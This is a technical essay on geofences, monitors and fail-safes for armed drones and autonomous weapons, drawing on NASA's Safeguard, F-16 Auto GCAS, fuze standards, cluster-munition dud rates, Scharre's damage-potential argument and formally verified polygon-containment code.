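In the simplest example, a drone flies straight at a boundary d metres away, and the controller sets its approach speed v directly. The designer can take h = d. This distance shrinks at speed v, so the inequality becomes v ≤ αd. With α at 0.5 per second, the drone may approach at up to 20 m/s from 40 metres away and up to 5 m/s from 10 metres away. If the drone can keep within this limit, it slows as it nears the boundary and never reaches it.

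A real drone cannot change its speed instantly. At 30 m/s, this filter does nothing until the drone is 60 metres from the boundary, but braking at 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 90 metres to stop. Hobbs and colleagues derive a better function that takes the braking limit into account. For this drone, it becomes h = 10d − v², which reaches zero when the remaining distance equals the stopping distance. If the controller now commands an acceleration u towards the boundary, and α is 1 per second, the inequality becomes u ≤ h/(2v) − 5. The table applies this inequality to a drone approaching at 14 m/s.

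| Distance to boundary | h | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 metres | 404 | 9.4, more than the drone can produce |
| 40 metres | 204 | 2.3 |
| 30 metres | 104 | −1.3, gentle braking |
| 24 metres | 44 | −3.4 |
| 19.6 metres | 0 | −5, full braking |

The filter starts intervening much earlier than the switch would, but more gently. A permitted command always exists because full braking stops h from falling.

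Finding such a function is much harder for an aircraft that has to roll before it can turn. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, construct several for an aircraft that must both avoid other traffic and stay inside a fence. They combine all the limits into one function and compare ways of making the filter use acceleration, pitch and roll together. Their evidence comes from simulations with a simple and a more detailed model of the aircraft's motion.

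Molnar and colleagues' formal guarantee assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command. They acknowledge that capping commands at the aircraft's limits would lose the guarantee, and they tune the filter so that its commands remain reasonable in the simulations. As the 30 m/s drone shows, a mathematically correct filter offers no protection if it commands braking that the vehicle cannot deliver.

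Filters suit movement limits because there is usually a slightly different course that is safe. They are of little use for release limits. Unless the weapon can choose another aim point, the program can only grant or refuse permission to fire.

### Safeguard

NASA's Safeguard is one of the most fully documented monitors built to enforce a geofence. *SAFEGUARD* (Dill, Young and Hayhurst, 2016) describes its design, which starts from the observation that losing an unmanned aircraft need not endanger anyone if it comes down in an empty area. A monitor that reliably keeps the aircraft over such an area could then make it acceptable to fly with cheap, uncertified parts.

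Safeguard has its own processor, power supply and position sensors. The sensors combine satellite navigation, inertial navigation and an altimeter. Safeguard can also carry a second positioning system that does not use satellites. The prototypes used Locata, a network of ground transmitters, which works only in areas that have them. During flight, Safeguard needs no information from any other system on board. Its outputs pass through optical isolators, which stop electrical signals from travelling back into the unit. The planned version measures about 2.5 by 5 by 7.5 centimetres and weighs about 230 grams.

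Before take-off, the operator loads the zones and a few numbers that describe how the aircraft flies. There can be one keep-in zone and many keep-out zones. Safeguard then tests the position by both ray casting and winding number, and maintains three boundaries for each zone:

- The hard boundary is the limit that the operator loaded, which the aircraft must never cross.
- The terminate boundary lies at a distance ε from the hard boundary, where ε is the farthest the aircraft could travel after a command to end the flight.
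- The warning boundary lies at ρε, where ρ is a number greater than one that the operator chooses.

The distance ε changes with the aircraft's motion. If a multicopter loses power at a height of 30 metres, it falls for about 2.5 seconds. Ignoring air resistance, it travels about 5 metres forwards during the fall if it was flying at 2 m/s, and about 20 metres if it was flying at 8 m/s. With ρ set to 1.5, the warning at 8 m/s would come 30 metres from the hard boundary.

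At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can turn the aircraft round. If the aircraft still reaches the terminate boundary, the autopilot is presumed to have lost control, and Safeguard signals a separate mechanism to end the flight. On an electric multicopter, that mechanism can disconnect the motors from the battery. This backup is very reliable because the aircraft needs no working software to fall, and once on the ground it stays inside the fence. A sailplane, however, can glide a long way without power, so the mechanism also has to move its control surfaces to bring it down. Whether an armed vehicle should be made to fall at all is a separate problem.

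Both outputs start in the "violation" state and change only when Safeguard has enough evidence that the aircraft complies with its limits. An aircraft therefore cannot take off if its monitor has not started properly.

The developers formally verified parts of the boundary software and wrote the software to a NASA standard for uncrewed, mission-critical space systems. Dill and colleagues ran the containment test on a million random points with one keep-in zone and three keep-out zones, and it classified every point correctly.

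Flight tests followed on several multicopters. A 2017 progress report by Young, Dill and colleagues, also titled *SAFEGUARD*, describes two sets of flights over NASA's Langley campus in Virginia. In one, an eight-rotor drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangular keep-in zone while Safeguard recorded its outputs without controlling anything. Safeguard had no false alarms or missed detections, and its warnings came farther from the boundary when the drone flew faster. The report does not give the number of crossings, so we cannot calculate an error rate.

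In the other set, the drone flew along a road at 8 m/s, 30 metres above the ground, on a route that led into a keep-out zone over a junction. When the warning came, the autopilot stopped the drone and moved it away. The autopilot then tried to resume the route and had to turn the drone back twice more, each time at a lower speed and closer to the zone. On another flight, the testers simulated an autopilot failure by making the drone ignore the warning. Safeguard's terminate signal made the drone land before it reached the zone.

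Landing the drone saved it but made the test less demanding than a real failure, since something on board still had to control the descent. Earlier prototypes did disconnect the motors in flight, and Dill and colleagues report that those terminations succeeded. Wind remained a problem, and Young and colleagues were still considering whether to calculate ε from the worst forecast wind or to forbid take-off above a certain wind speed. They also needed to test more types of aircraft, including fixed-wing ones.

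Safeguard shows that a small, separate unit can predict a boundary violation and stop a slow multicopter in time. This is limited evidence for weapons, because the tests did not involve an enemy, a munition, anything near the speed of a missile, or an operator who wanted the aircraft to cross the boundary.

### Inside the autopilot or on its own processor

Most commercial drones with a geofence run it on the autopilot's processor, where it shares sensors and an operating system with the flight program. This adds no weight and costs almost nothing, but one fault can disable both. The table compares this arrangement with a separate unit like Safeguard.

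| Fault | Fence inside the autopilot | Fence on its own processor, with its own power cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot software freezes | The fence may freeze too | The monitor still works and can end the flight |
| Autopilot ignores a warning | Nothing else can act | The terminate signal bypasses the autopilot |
| The drone's position sensor fails | Both programs use the wrong position | The monitor uses its own sensors |
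| Satellite signals are false or missing | Both programs are affected | The monitor is affected too, unless it has another position source |
| The fence program itself fails | It may disturb the autopilot or let the drone leave | It may bring down a healthy drone or let a faulty one leave |

A rough calculation shows the value of independence. Suppose the autopilot would send the drone out of its area on one flight in a thousand, and the monitor would fail to stop it one time in a thousand. If these failures are independent, a breach happens on one flight in a million. If a shared fault also disables both on one flight in ten thousand, the breach rate rises about a hundredfold, and improving either program separately makes almost no difference. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues accept in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that an aircraft with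 good sensors could run Safeguard's functions inside its existing system, but they expect some loss of assurance.

Fly-aways also happen to military aircraft. Dill and colleagues cite the MQ-8 Fire Scout, a US Navy unmanned helicopter that stopped responding to commands during a test in August 2010 and entered protected airspace around Washington. *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, cites another drone that flew away from Fort Huachuca in Arizona, and rates a breach of a geographic limit as potentially catastrophic. A fence that relied on the operator's commands would have failed when the Fire Scout stopped responding to them. An onboard monitor with its own means of ending the flight might have stopped the helicopter, but only if the monitor's designers had allowed the aircraft to crash.

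The monitor itself also needs checks. Hobbs and colleagues list regular "heartbeat" signals, whose absence shows that a component has stopped, and tests that reject implausible sensor readings. The designer must also decide what happens when a check fails. This is difficult for a geofence because ending the flight may destroy an aircraft that was in no danger of crossing the boundary.

### A record from fighter aircraft

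The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on fighters since 2014, when it began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The limit it enforces is the ground. The system predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored terrain map and takes over when the path, with a margin, would touch the terrain. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

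In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor called three times for him to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The pilot was the primary controller, and the monitor could take over without any information about why he had stopped flying the aircraft.

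Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or if a part it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, select a smaller margin for low flying or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues consider this ranking critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

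In a 1995 study of what counts as interference, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. For each recovery, the engineers measured how many seconds later the pilot could have pulled up without hitting the ground. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother an alert pilot if it started with less than 1.5 seconds remaining. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 300 metres in that time. A margin must be at least as long as the stopping or turning distance, and this study added a maximum based on what users will tolerate.

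The record shows that a simple backup action can override the controller of a combat aircraft and save it, and that pilots will accept this. It is weaker evidence for a geofence on a weapon, because the ground does not move, nobody falsifies terrain data to make an F-16 crash, and the pilot wants the system to work. A fence that protects people outside a strike area may frustrate the person who launched the weapon. If that person can turn it off as easily as a pilot can turn off Auto GCAS, it works only as long as they want it to. The ranking of priorities would also have to change, because a release limit that puts not interfering with the user above preventing harm would permit the doubtful strikes it exists to stop.

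### Rockets that destroy themselves

Space rockets have a more drastic backup, a flight termination system that destroys a rocket that could otherwise endanger people outside its planned corridor. On some rockets, an officer on the ground sends the command, while on others an autonomous onboard system decides by comparing the rocket's position and velocity with rules engineers loaded before launch. Redundant units guard against the failure of any one unit.

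The monitor's command enforces the fence only if the weapon responds in time. On the first flight of SpaceX's complete Starship rocket, in April 2023, the rocket lost control and the onboard system ordered its destruction, but it broke up only after an unexpected delay. Even a correct proof that the software issued the command in time would not have covered that delay. A weapon's margin has the same weakness if the designer calculates it from an assumed response to the monitor's command.

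Testing the mechanism thoroughly is expensive. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails no more than once in a thousand commands, a tester would need about 3,000 successes in a row. No one runs that many trials on whole rockets, so engineers test components separately and infer the whole system's reliability from the results. Makers of small, cheap weapons could afford more trials of the whole system than rocket makers can. They would still have to repeat those trials in wartime conditions, because rockets are launched from controlled sites, on routes chosen to avoid people, and without an enemy trying to disable the termination system.

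## What the weapon does when something goes wrong

A civilian drone that fails can usually come down somewhere empty, and NASA's Safeguard relies on this when it cuts the motors. An armed drone that falls from 100 metres hits the ground at up to about 160 km/h with a warhead on board. The warhead may explode or lie there until someone picks it up. Staying in the air only postpones the problem, because the battery or fuel runs out. No state is safe everywhere, so the designer has to look for the one that does the least harm where the weapon is.

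The fail-safe has to deal with both the warhead and the vehicle. Self-destruction deals with both, but disarming affects only the warhead, so the designer has to combine it with a return, a loiter or a landing.

| Action | Over a city | Over friendly troops | Over ground the enemy holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Leaves the city, but may cross other inhabited places | Takes a possibly faulty weapon towards its own base | Little risk of capture if it gets home |
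| Loiter | Stays above people until its power runs out | Gives troops time to take cover or restore the link | Comes down intact when its power runs out |
| Land | Leaves explosives in a street or on a roof | Troops can guard it and call a disposal team | Gives the enemy an intact weapon |
| Disarm | Makes an explosion much less likely, but the vehicle can still hit someone | Makes recovery less dangerous | The enemy may repair the weapon or reuse its explosive |
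| Self-destruct | Blast and fragments hit people nearby | Blast and fragments hit people nearby | Leaves the least to capture, if it works |

The weapon's owner and the people below it may rank these actions differently. An army that fears capture will favour self-destruction, which is the worst outcome for a family in the house underneath. Even a small charge can kill. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes an Israeli bomblet with 44 grams of explosive, whose fragments are likely to be lethal within 10 to 12 metres. The weapon could use a map to self-destruct only over empty land, but it would need to know its position, and losing that position may be what triggered the fail-safe.

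### Triggers and priorities

A designer can write the fail-safe as a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and has fixed rules for moving between them. The example here, for an armed multicopter, has five states: mission, loiter, return, land and fall. The table lists its triggers, most urgent first.

| Priority | Trigger | Test | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fence breach | The drone gets so close to the boundary that a fall would only just end inside | Fall: cut the motors |
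| 2 | Lost position | The possible position error reaches 50 metres | Land at once |
| 3 | Low power | The remaining charge is only a fifth more than the trip home needs | Return |
| 4 | Time expired | The mission clock reaches its limit | Return |
| 5 | Lost link | No valid signal arrives for 30 seconds | Loiter for five minutes, then return |

Any trigger immediately withdraws permission to release. If several are active, the one highest in the table determines the new state. The drone can move to a more drastic state by itself, but only a person can return it to the mission. If it could return by itself, a weak radio link could make it alternate between attacking and withdrawing.

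Fail-safe triggers often occur together, because one cause can produce several. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how eight F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, had all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. A drone with a similar fault might lose its communications link and its position at the same time. Jamming can have the same effect, and an enemy may use it to trigger the fail-safe.

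Suppose jamming cuts off both the link and satellite navigation when the drone is 12 kilometres from base. The drone switches to inertial navigation, with an error that starts at 10 metres and grows by a metre every second. After 30 seconds, the lost-link trigger makes it loiter. Ten seconds later, the error reaches 50 metres, and the lost-position trigger makes it land. The landing point is close to the drone's estimated position, but it may be among enemy soldiers.

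If the designer had ranked lost link above lost position, the drone would have finished its five-minute wait and then flown home at 30 m/s. If a village lay 9 kilometres along the route and 250 metres to one side, the drone would pass it after 630 seconds, when its position estimate could be off by 640 metres. It could fly directly over the village while its own data showed it on course.

A more elaborate rule could reduce both risks. The drone would skip the wait and fly home while its possible error was much smaller than the distance to the nearest keep-out zone. It could then cover 8 kilometres and land 1 kilometre short of the village, with an error of about 300 metres. This rule needs a map and a reliable estimate of how fast the error grows, so the fail-safe would depend on more data that could be wrong.

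A computer can check the simple version completely, because five triggers that are each on or off give only 32 combinations, or 160 cases across the five states. The check can show that every case has exactly one outcome and that none permits release while a trigger is active, but not that the designer chose the right order.

It also cannot show that the vehicle will carry out the command. A return depends on a working autopilot, and an order to return might have had no effect on the Fire Scout that stopped responding near Washington. The most urgent trigger in the example therefore needs its own switch to cut the motors, as Safeguard has.

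### Why a fuze starts unarmed

A weapon that fails before it arms is much less likely to explode. The fuze, the device that sets off the warhead, is designed around this fact. According to the slides in *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. Second World War fuzes were the first to require two independent signs of a launch. American fuzes now follow a military standard, MIL-STD-1316, whose current edition is *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017).

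In a typical artillery shell, the arming chain works like this:

1. In storage, a barrier separates the sensitive detonator from the main charge, and two locks hold the barrier in place.
2. The acceleration of firing releases one lock.
3. The shell's spin releases the other.
4. After a delay that takes the shell clear of the gun crew, the barrier moves aside and the fuze is armed.
5. Impact or a timer sets off the detonator, which sets off the main charge.

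Each lock must be able to prevent accidental arming on its own, and the two must respond to different physical stimuli. Shells in a crate that falls off a lorry are jolted, but they do not also spin as they would in flight. Designers must also avoid stimuli that a munition could meet before launch, and at least one lock must respond to something that happens only after launch begins.

The previous edition of the standard, *MIL-STD-1316E*, permits no more than one fuze in a million to arm or go off before someone deliberately starts the arming sequence. For munitions fired from a tube, up to one in ten thousand may arm before leaving the tube. A manufacturer would have to test about three million fuzes without a failure to show the first rate with 95 per cent confidence by trials alone. The standard therefore requires the rate to be calculated, then supported by tests and analysis as far as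 practical. As with an autopilot and its monitor, the failure probabilities of two locks can be multiplied together only if no single cause can defeat both.

A geofence could add another condition, so that the fuze arms only inside the permitted area, but it should not replace either of the physical locks. The *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, a set of training slides on the standard, considers a fuze that arms when the guidance computer reports eight seconds of strong acceleration. The slides reject this as a valid sign of launch. One of the answers they offer, and the likely reason, is that the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly. A navigation computer's report that the weapon is inside the geofence has the same weakness.

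The warhead is unarmed by default because most faults, such as a dead battery, a broken wire or a frozen processor, result in no signal being sent. A warhead that stayed live until it received a command to disarm would remain live after any of these faults, while one that needs a continuing signal to arm would be left unarmed. The drawback is that the weapon sometimes fails to explode when its user needs it to, and leaves unexploded material behind.

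Arming can also be irreversible. On the M85 bomblet, a pin locks the moving part of the fuze once it reaches the armed position, and disposal teams can't push it back by hand as they often do with older types. Once a weapon with such a fuze has armed, it can't disarm in flight. A designer who wants disarming as a fail-safe can keep a loitering weapon unarmed during flight and search, and let it arm only after the last release check. Most of the triggers in the table would then occur while the weapon is still unarmed.

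Electrical fuzes can also drain the stored energy that would fire the detonator. *MIL-STD-1316E* requires this within 30 minutes of a fuze failure or the end of the period in which the fuze can arm. It also requires features that help disposal teams make the munition safe, in case the automatic measures fail.

### How often self-destruction works

Armies have decades of experience with munitions designed to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Much of it comes from submunitions, bomblets that a shell, rocket or bomb scatters in large numbers, and from scatterable mines, which aircraft or artillery lay on the surface. Clearance teams have found far higher failure rates than manufacturers and armies claim.

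The M85 was widely regarded as the best submunition of its kind. An artillery shell holds 49 of these bomblets. As each one falls, its spin and the drag on a ribbon arm the fuze, and the last step of arming lights a slow-burning delay. The bomblet should explode on impact. If it does not, the delay should set it off 5 to 7 seconds later. The manufacturer claims a dud rate below 1 per cent, according to the Israeli news site Ynetnews, and British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74 per cent.

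Norway tested 9,408 of the bomblets on flat, hard gravel in 2006 and found 104 duds, or 1.11 per cent. This low rate is weak evidence for the self-destruct device, which hardly had a chance to act because the impact fuze nearly always worked on hard ground. Only 26 bomblets exploded because of the delay, and in nine others the fuze had armed but the delay failed, so the device worked 74 per cent of the time. With so few cases, its true reliability in those conditions could be anywhere from about 57 to 88 per cent. Without the device, the dud rate would have been 1.38 per cent.

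Israel used the M85 in Lebanon in 2006, but nobody outside the Israeli forces knew how many shells had landed. To work out the number, King and colleagues had clearance teams search three sites, on and below the surface, and count the empty shell casings and the burnt-out units from the shells' bases. The researchers multiplied the number of shells by 49, the number of M85s in each, and compared the result with the number of duds.

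| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | 4 at most | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The researchers left out shells that had failed to open properly, which lowered these figures. Three such shells at CBU 601 Alpha produced another 43 duds. The choice of sites raised the figures, because the list included only places where someone had reported an unexploded bomblet.

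By a rough calculation, if the true rate were 1 per cent, about 61 per cent of shells would leave no duds and might never be noticed. The remaining shells would have an average dud rate of about 2.6 per cent. This selection effect therefore doesn't explain a rate near 10 per cent, though that rate is based on only eight shells. Another clearance group quickly searched a different site and estimated 1.5 to 3 per cent, but it expected a full search to find more. In a news report titled *Lebanon*, Chris Clark, who managed the UN's mine clearance in the south, put the average at 6 per cent or more.

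About half the duds from shells that opened normally were fully armed, so both the impact fuze and the self-destruct delay had failed. The delay is a backup, but it is not independent of the impact fuze, because neither works unless the fuze has armed and both use the same detonator. A geofence that runs on the autopilot's processor has the same weakness.

The unarmed duds were dangerous too. King and colleagues cite tests in which forces comparable to those of rough handling or transport armed such bomblets and set them off. In April 2007, a woman in the village of Aynata died when she disturbed a buried M85 in her garden. A fail-safe that stops halfway through arming may leave a weapon that looks safe but can still explode.

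American scatterable mines have a more elaborate fail-safe. A timer destroys the mine after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If the timer fails, the battery should run down within 120 days and leave the mine unable to fire, which is called self-deactivation. The timer acts early, so a mine set for 4 hours may explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes. A mine also tests its circuits before it arms, and about one in 200 fails this test and destroys itself immediately.

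GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, compares the claimed reliability of these mines with their record in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon claimed that self-destruction worked 99.99 per cent of the time and self-deactivation more than 99.999 per cent. It had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground and found none live afterwards, which supports the first figure for those conditions. US forces reported using about 118,000 of the mines in the war. At the claimed rate, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct, but the contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of Kuwait reported 1,977 such failures.

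The Department of Defense (2002) objected that the contractor had misidentified ordnance. Its best example was that the contractor reported 746 duds of one artillery-fired antitank mine, although US forces had fired only 432. This discrepancy is serious, but discarding every artillery-fired mine in the count still leaves 1,046 reported duds from the air-dropped Gator system. Those duds are 0.9 per cent of the 116,770 Gator mines that US forces used, about 90 times the claimed rate, and the count excludes duds in the other six sectors.

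GAO replied that the department had offered no alternative data and had used the contractor's figures in its own study. The contractor's pay depended on the area it cleared, so it had no obvious reason to inflate the count. More than one explanation remains possible, including that US forces used more mines than they recorded.

The two sides may also have counted different things. A mine that never arms will not self-destruct, and in tests of the Gator, 3 per cent of the antitank mines and 5 per cent of the antipersonnel mines that survived landing did not arm. A test that counts only live mines would leave these out, while a clearance team would report them as duds. Unarmed mines could account for the whole 0.9 per cent, but they would not explain the figure in an Army field manual, which says that 2 to 5 per cent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. They also would not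 explain why some clearance workers believed that Gator mines had exploded by themselves more than a year after the war.

| Munition | Source of the figure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| M85 | Manufacturer's claim | Under 1% |
| M85 | Norwegian firing test on hard gravel | 1.11% |
| M85 | Three cleared sites in Lebanon | 9.6% to 12.2% |
| US scatterable mines | Pentagon's claim, with proving-ground tests | 0.01% |
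| Gator mines | Duds reported in one sector of Kuwait, as a share of all those used | 0.9% or more |

Tests can also overstate failures. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* mentions a dud rate of 23 per cent for rockets that testers had first cooled to about −32 °C, far below temperatures in the Gulf. A failure rate therefore means little without the test conditions, and an autonomous weapon's fail-safe needs trials in the heat, mud and vegetation where it will operate.

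Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) says that no newer cluster munition meaningfully changes the conclusions about the M85. The organisation campaigns against these weapons and its notice gives no test results for the newer types, so this is more informed opinion than measurement. The notice also points out that small size forces designers to trade reliability for effect. A loitering weapon has room for a self-destruct charge with its own detonator and power supply, so it should self-destruct more reliably than a 292-gram bomblet, but its maker would have to demonstrate how much more reliably.

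Self-destruction protects friendly troops only if they know where and for how long to stay away. The Army complained after the war that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without recording or reporting them. Ground units had found themselves moving through minefields they didn't know existed. Even where bomb disposal teams knew the location of Gator mines, they waited 22 days, about one and a half times the longest timer setting, before approaching them.

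### Scharre's case for limiting the damage

Even if some failures can't be prevented, a designer can limit the harm each one does. This is the core of Scharre's argument about autonomous weapons, which he wrote at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. He assumed for the sake of argument that the weapons normally work and that their use is lawful.

According to Scharre, typical software contains 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines, and rigorous testing can reduce this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even after rigorous testing it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Other failures occur when parts that work correctly interact in ways nobody foresaw, and testers cannot try every combination. An enemy will also look for weak points. Better engineering makes failures rarer, but Scharre thinks they are inevitable in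 complex systems given enough time.

The risk depends on the consequences of a failure as well as its probability. Scharre uses the term *damage potential* for the harm a faulty system could do before a person corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on its explosive power, targets, rate of fire and ammunition, the area it can reach, and the time until someone intervenes. Identical weapons share flaws, so he also adds up the damage potential of all those in use.

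Suppose a weapon carries 12 munitions, fires one every ten seconds and starts to mistake civilian vehicles for tanks. An operator who approves each shot and sees the result can stop the weapon after the first mistake. A supervisor who needs a minute to notice and intervene can stop it after six shots. With no communications link, the weapon fires all 12. Fifty weapons with the same fault and no link fire 600.

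Scharre concludes that a person who must approve each engagement is a natural fail-safe, and that armies should keep one whenever possible. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* makes a similar argument and compares this person to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices plunge. After the US Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, its operators could disable it before it hit more because they were beside it. A software kill switch for a distant weapon works only while the communications link is up and the weapon still responds.

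One objection is that people are poor fail-safes. Scharre himself says that a driver who may grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic has an "illusion of control". He also describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot went into its safe state, which was to disengage and hand control to the pilots. The aircraft was flying normally, and within 11 seconds the pilots had correctly identified the fault. They then misread what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died.

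The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Scharre cites, raises another objection. He argues that robots could reduce civilian casualties. If he is right, requiring human approval could add mistakes on ordinary missions to prevent a rare disaster. Whether the requirement is justified then depends on how rare and how large the disaster is. Suppose weapons with human approval make ten wrongful strikes in 1,000 missions. Autonomous weapons make five, but on one further mission a weapon runs out of control and fires all 12 of its munitions at the wrong targets. The total is 17, which justifies Scharre's caution. If each weapon carries only three munitions, the total is eight, which supports Arkin's position.

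The invented figures suggest that smaller magazines, time limits and geofences can limit damage, as a person can. These limits also work without a radio link. This matters because jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting an autonomous weapon, and it removes the human fail-safe just when the weapon is most likely to be working alone. Scharre's list of factors includes ammunition and geographic reach, and a release limit reduces the reach.

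The claim that failure is inevitable is also weaker for small programs. Scharre mentions that NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's 500,000 lines of code through slow, expensive work, and he argues that nobody could do the same for millions of lines. A fence and its state machine might need only a few thousand. Every weapon of the same type would still run the same code, so a single error in the fence program could release all 50 weapons in the example at once, but a proof that rules out that error would also apply to all of them.

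## What can be proved about the fence program

There are four things to prove about a fence program: that the geometry is right, that the computer's rounded arithmetic gives the same answers as the geometry, that the vehicle cannot cross the boundary between two checks, and that the machine code does what the source code specifies. Researchers have proved results of all four kinds, but in separate projects with different tools, so the results do not add up to a proof of one complete fence.

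### The geometry

PolyCARP, the NASA package that counts quarter turns round the vehicle, comes with proofs in the Prototype Verification System, or PVS. This is an interactive theorem prover, in which a person guides the argument and the software checks every step. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle (2018), in *The MINERVA Software Development Process*, list theorems about the package's main functions. Four of them matter most for a fence:

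- The ray-casting function reports a crossing exactly when some point of the edge lies due north of the vehicle.
- The function that compares two edges reports them as too close exactly when a point on one is within a set buffer distance of a point on the other.
- The function that looks for the nearest edge never picks one that is farther away than another.
- If the vehicle has left a keep-in zone, the recovery point that the program suggests is inside the zone.

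"Exactly when" rules out errors in both directions, like the two-part specification of the one-dimensional fence. The proofs use algebra that most engineers could follow, but there are so many special cases that a person can easily lose track of them. A prover rejects any proof that leaves one out. NASA's *PolyCARP* page offers the package and its PVS models under an open-source licence, so anyone can rerun the proofs.

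The functions are meant for well-formed polygons, so PolyCARP checks that the corners run counterclockwise, that edges which don't share a corner are at least the buffer distance apart, and that no corner is too sharp. The theorem about recovery points must depend on this check, because with a malformed polygon the recovery function can fail to find a point and return the position it started from. A weapon should run the check before launch and stay disarmed if the polygon fails.

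Specifying what "inside" means is surprisingly hard. In *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, Moscato, Titolo and colleagues rely on a PVS proof that the winding-number method always agrees with another containment algorithm. They then assume that a winding number of zero means the point is outside. Proving this from a definition that doesn't mention any algorithm might require formalising the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve that never crosses itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Two algorithms that always agree could both be wrong, although this is unlikely when they work so differently.

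*Polygon Processing for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* recommends theorem provers for this kind of software, but reports that for many geometrical properties no definition matches intuition in every case. Suppose two permitted areas share an edge. If the edge belongs to neither, a vehicle crossing from one to the other is briefly outside both. If it belongs to both, a rule that assigns each point to one area fails for points on the edge. The designer has to choose a definition, and a prover can only show that the program follows it.

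All these theorems concern a mathematical model. NASA's engineers translated the model by hand into Java, C++ and Python, then ran the model and the code on the same inputs and compared the results. They used 500 polygons with 200 positions each, and placed many of the positions on or near an edge or in line with a corner. The comparison exposed four bugs, all in the code.

One bug made a loop in the Java version stop too early, so it never checked the polygon's last edge. For a position right beside that edge, the program returned a recovery point almost 700 metres away. A C++ loop in another function had the same bug, which caused that function to reject well-formed polygons. A third bug made the program return a recovery point that had already failed its test. In the fourth, the code compared a direction with itself instead of with the next edge, so the condition was always true. After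 the repairs, the code agreed with the model on the whole test set. This is good evidence that the translation is right, but the tests covered only a sample of the possible inputs.

### Rounded numbers

The proved model uses exact numbers, but a computer keeps only a fixed number of digits. Suppose the northern edge of a fence is at 5,400,000 metres on a map grid, and a cheap processor stores positions in 32-bit floating-point form. At this size, the stored values are half a metre apart. If the vehicle is at 5,400,000.2 metres, the processor stores 5,400,000. A program that accepts points on the edge then reports that the vehicle is inside, although it is 20 centimetres outside.

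With 64-bit numbers the steps shrink to about a billionth of a metre, but the same thing can happen. In an example by Moscato and colleagues, an edge runs from (1, 1) to (3, 2), and the vehicle is at about (2.0000000000000002, 1.5), just outside the polygon. The nearest number to its x-coordinate that the computer can store is 2, which puts the vehicle at the edge's midpoint. Seen from the vehicle, the ends of the edge are in opposite quadrants, so the program multiplies crosswise to find the edge's direction. The exact result is a tiny negative number, so the edge should count as −2, but the computer gets zero, which the program counts as +2. The quarter turns then add up to 4 instead of 0, so the program reports that the vehicle is inside.

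If the units are kilometres, this vehicle is outside by less than the width of an atom, and any buffer along the edge covers the error. Rounding can also affect distant edges, which is a more serious problem. At about (4, 1.0000000000000001), the vehicle is well clear of the same edge but almost exactly level with the corner at (1, 1). Rounding moves that corner into the neighbouring quadrant, so the edge counts as 0 instead of −1. The corner also belongs to a second edge, whose count should be wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the total should still be right. Moscato and colleagues describe this cancellation as a conjecture but know of no proof. Without a proof, a buffer along the edges does not guarantee a correct answer.

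Their solution extends the method that Titolo and colleagues published in 2018. Where the original program compares a number with zero, the modified program compares it with e, an upper bound on the rounding error in that number. The table shows how this changes the crosswise calculation, in which a positive result means counterclockwise.

| Computed result | Original program | Program with the error bound |
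|---|---|---|
| Well above zero (more than e) | Counterclockwise, +2 | Counterclockwise, +2 |
| Between zero and e | Counterclockwise, +2 | Warning |
| Between −e and zero | Clockwise, −2 | Warning |
| Well below zero (less than −e) | Clockwise, −2 | Clockwise, −2 |

The comparisons that decide a corner's quadrant change in the same way. If any edge produces a warning, the whole check returns a warning. The resulting theorem is that whenever the program answers "inside" or "outside", exact arithmetic would give the same answer. In the example, the computed result is zero, so the program returns a warning instead of the wrong verdict.

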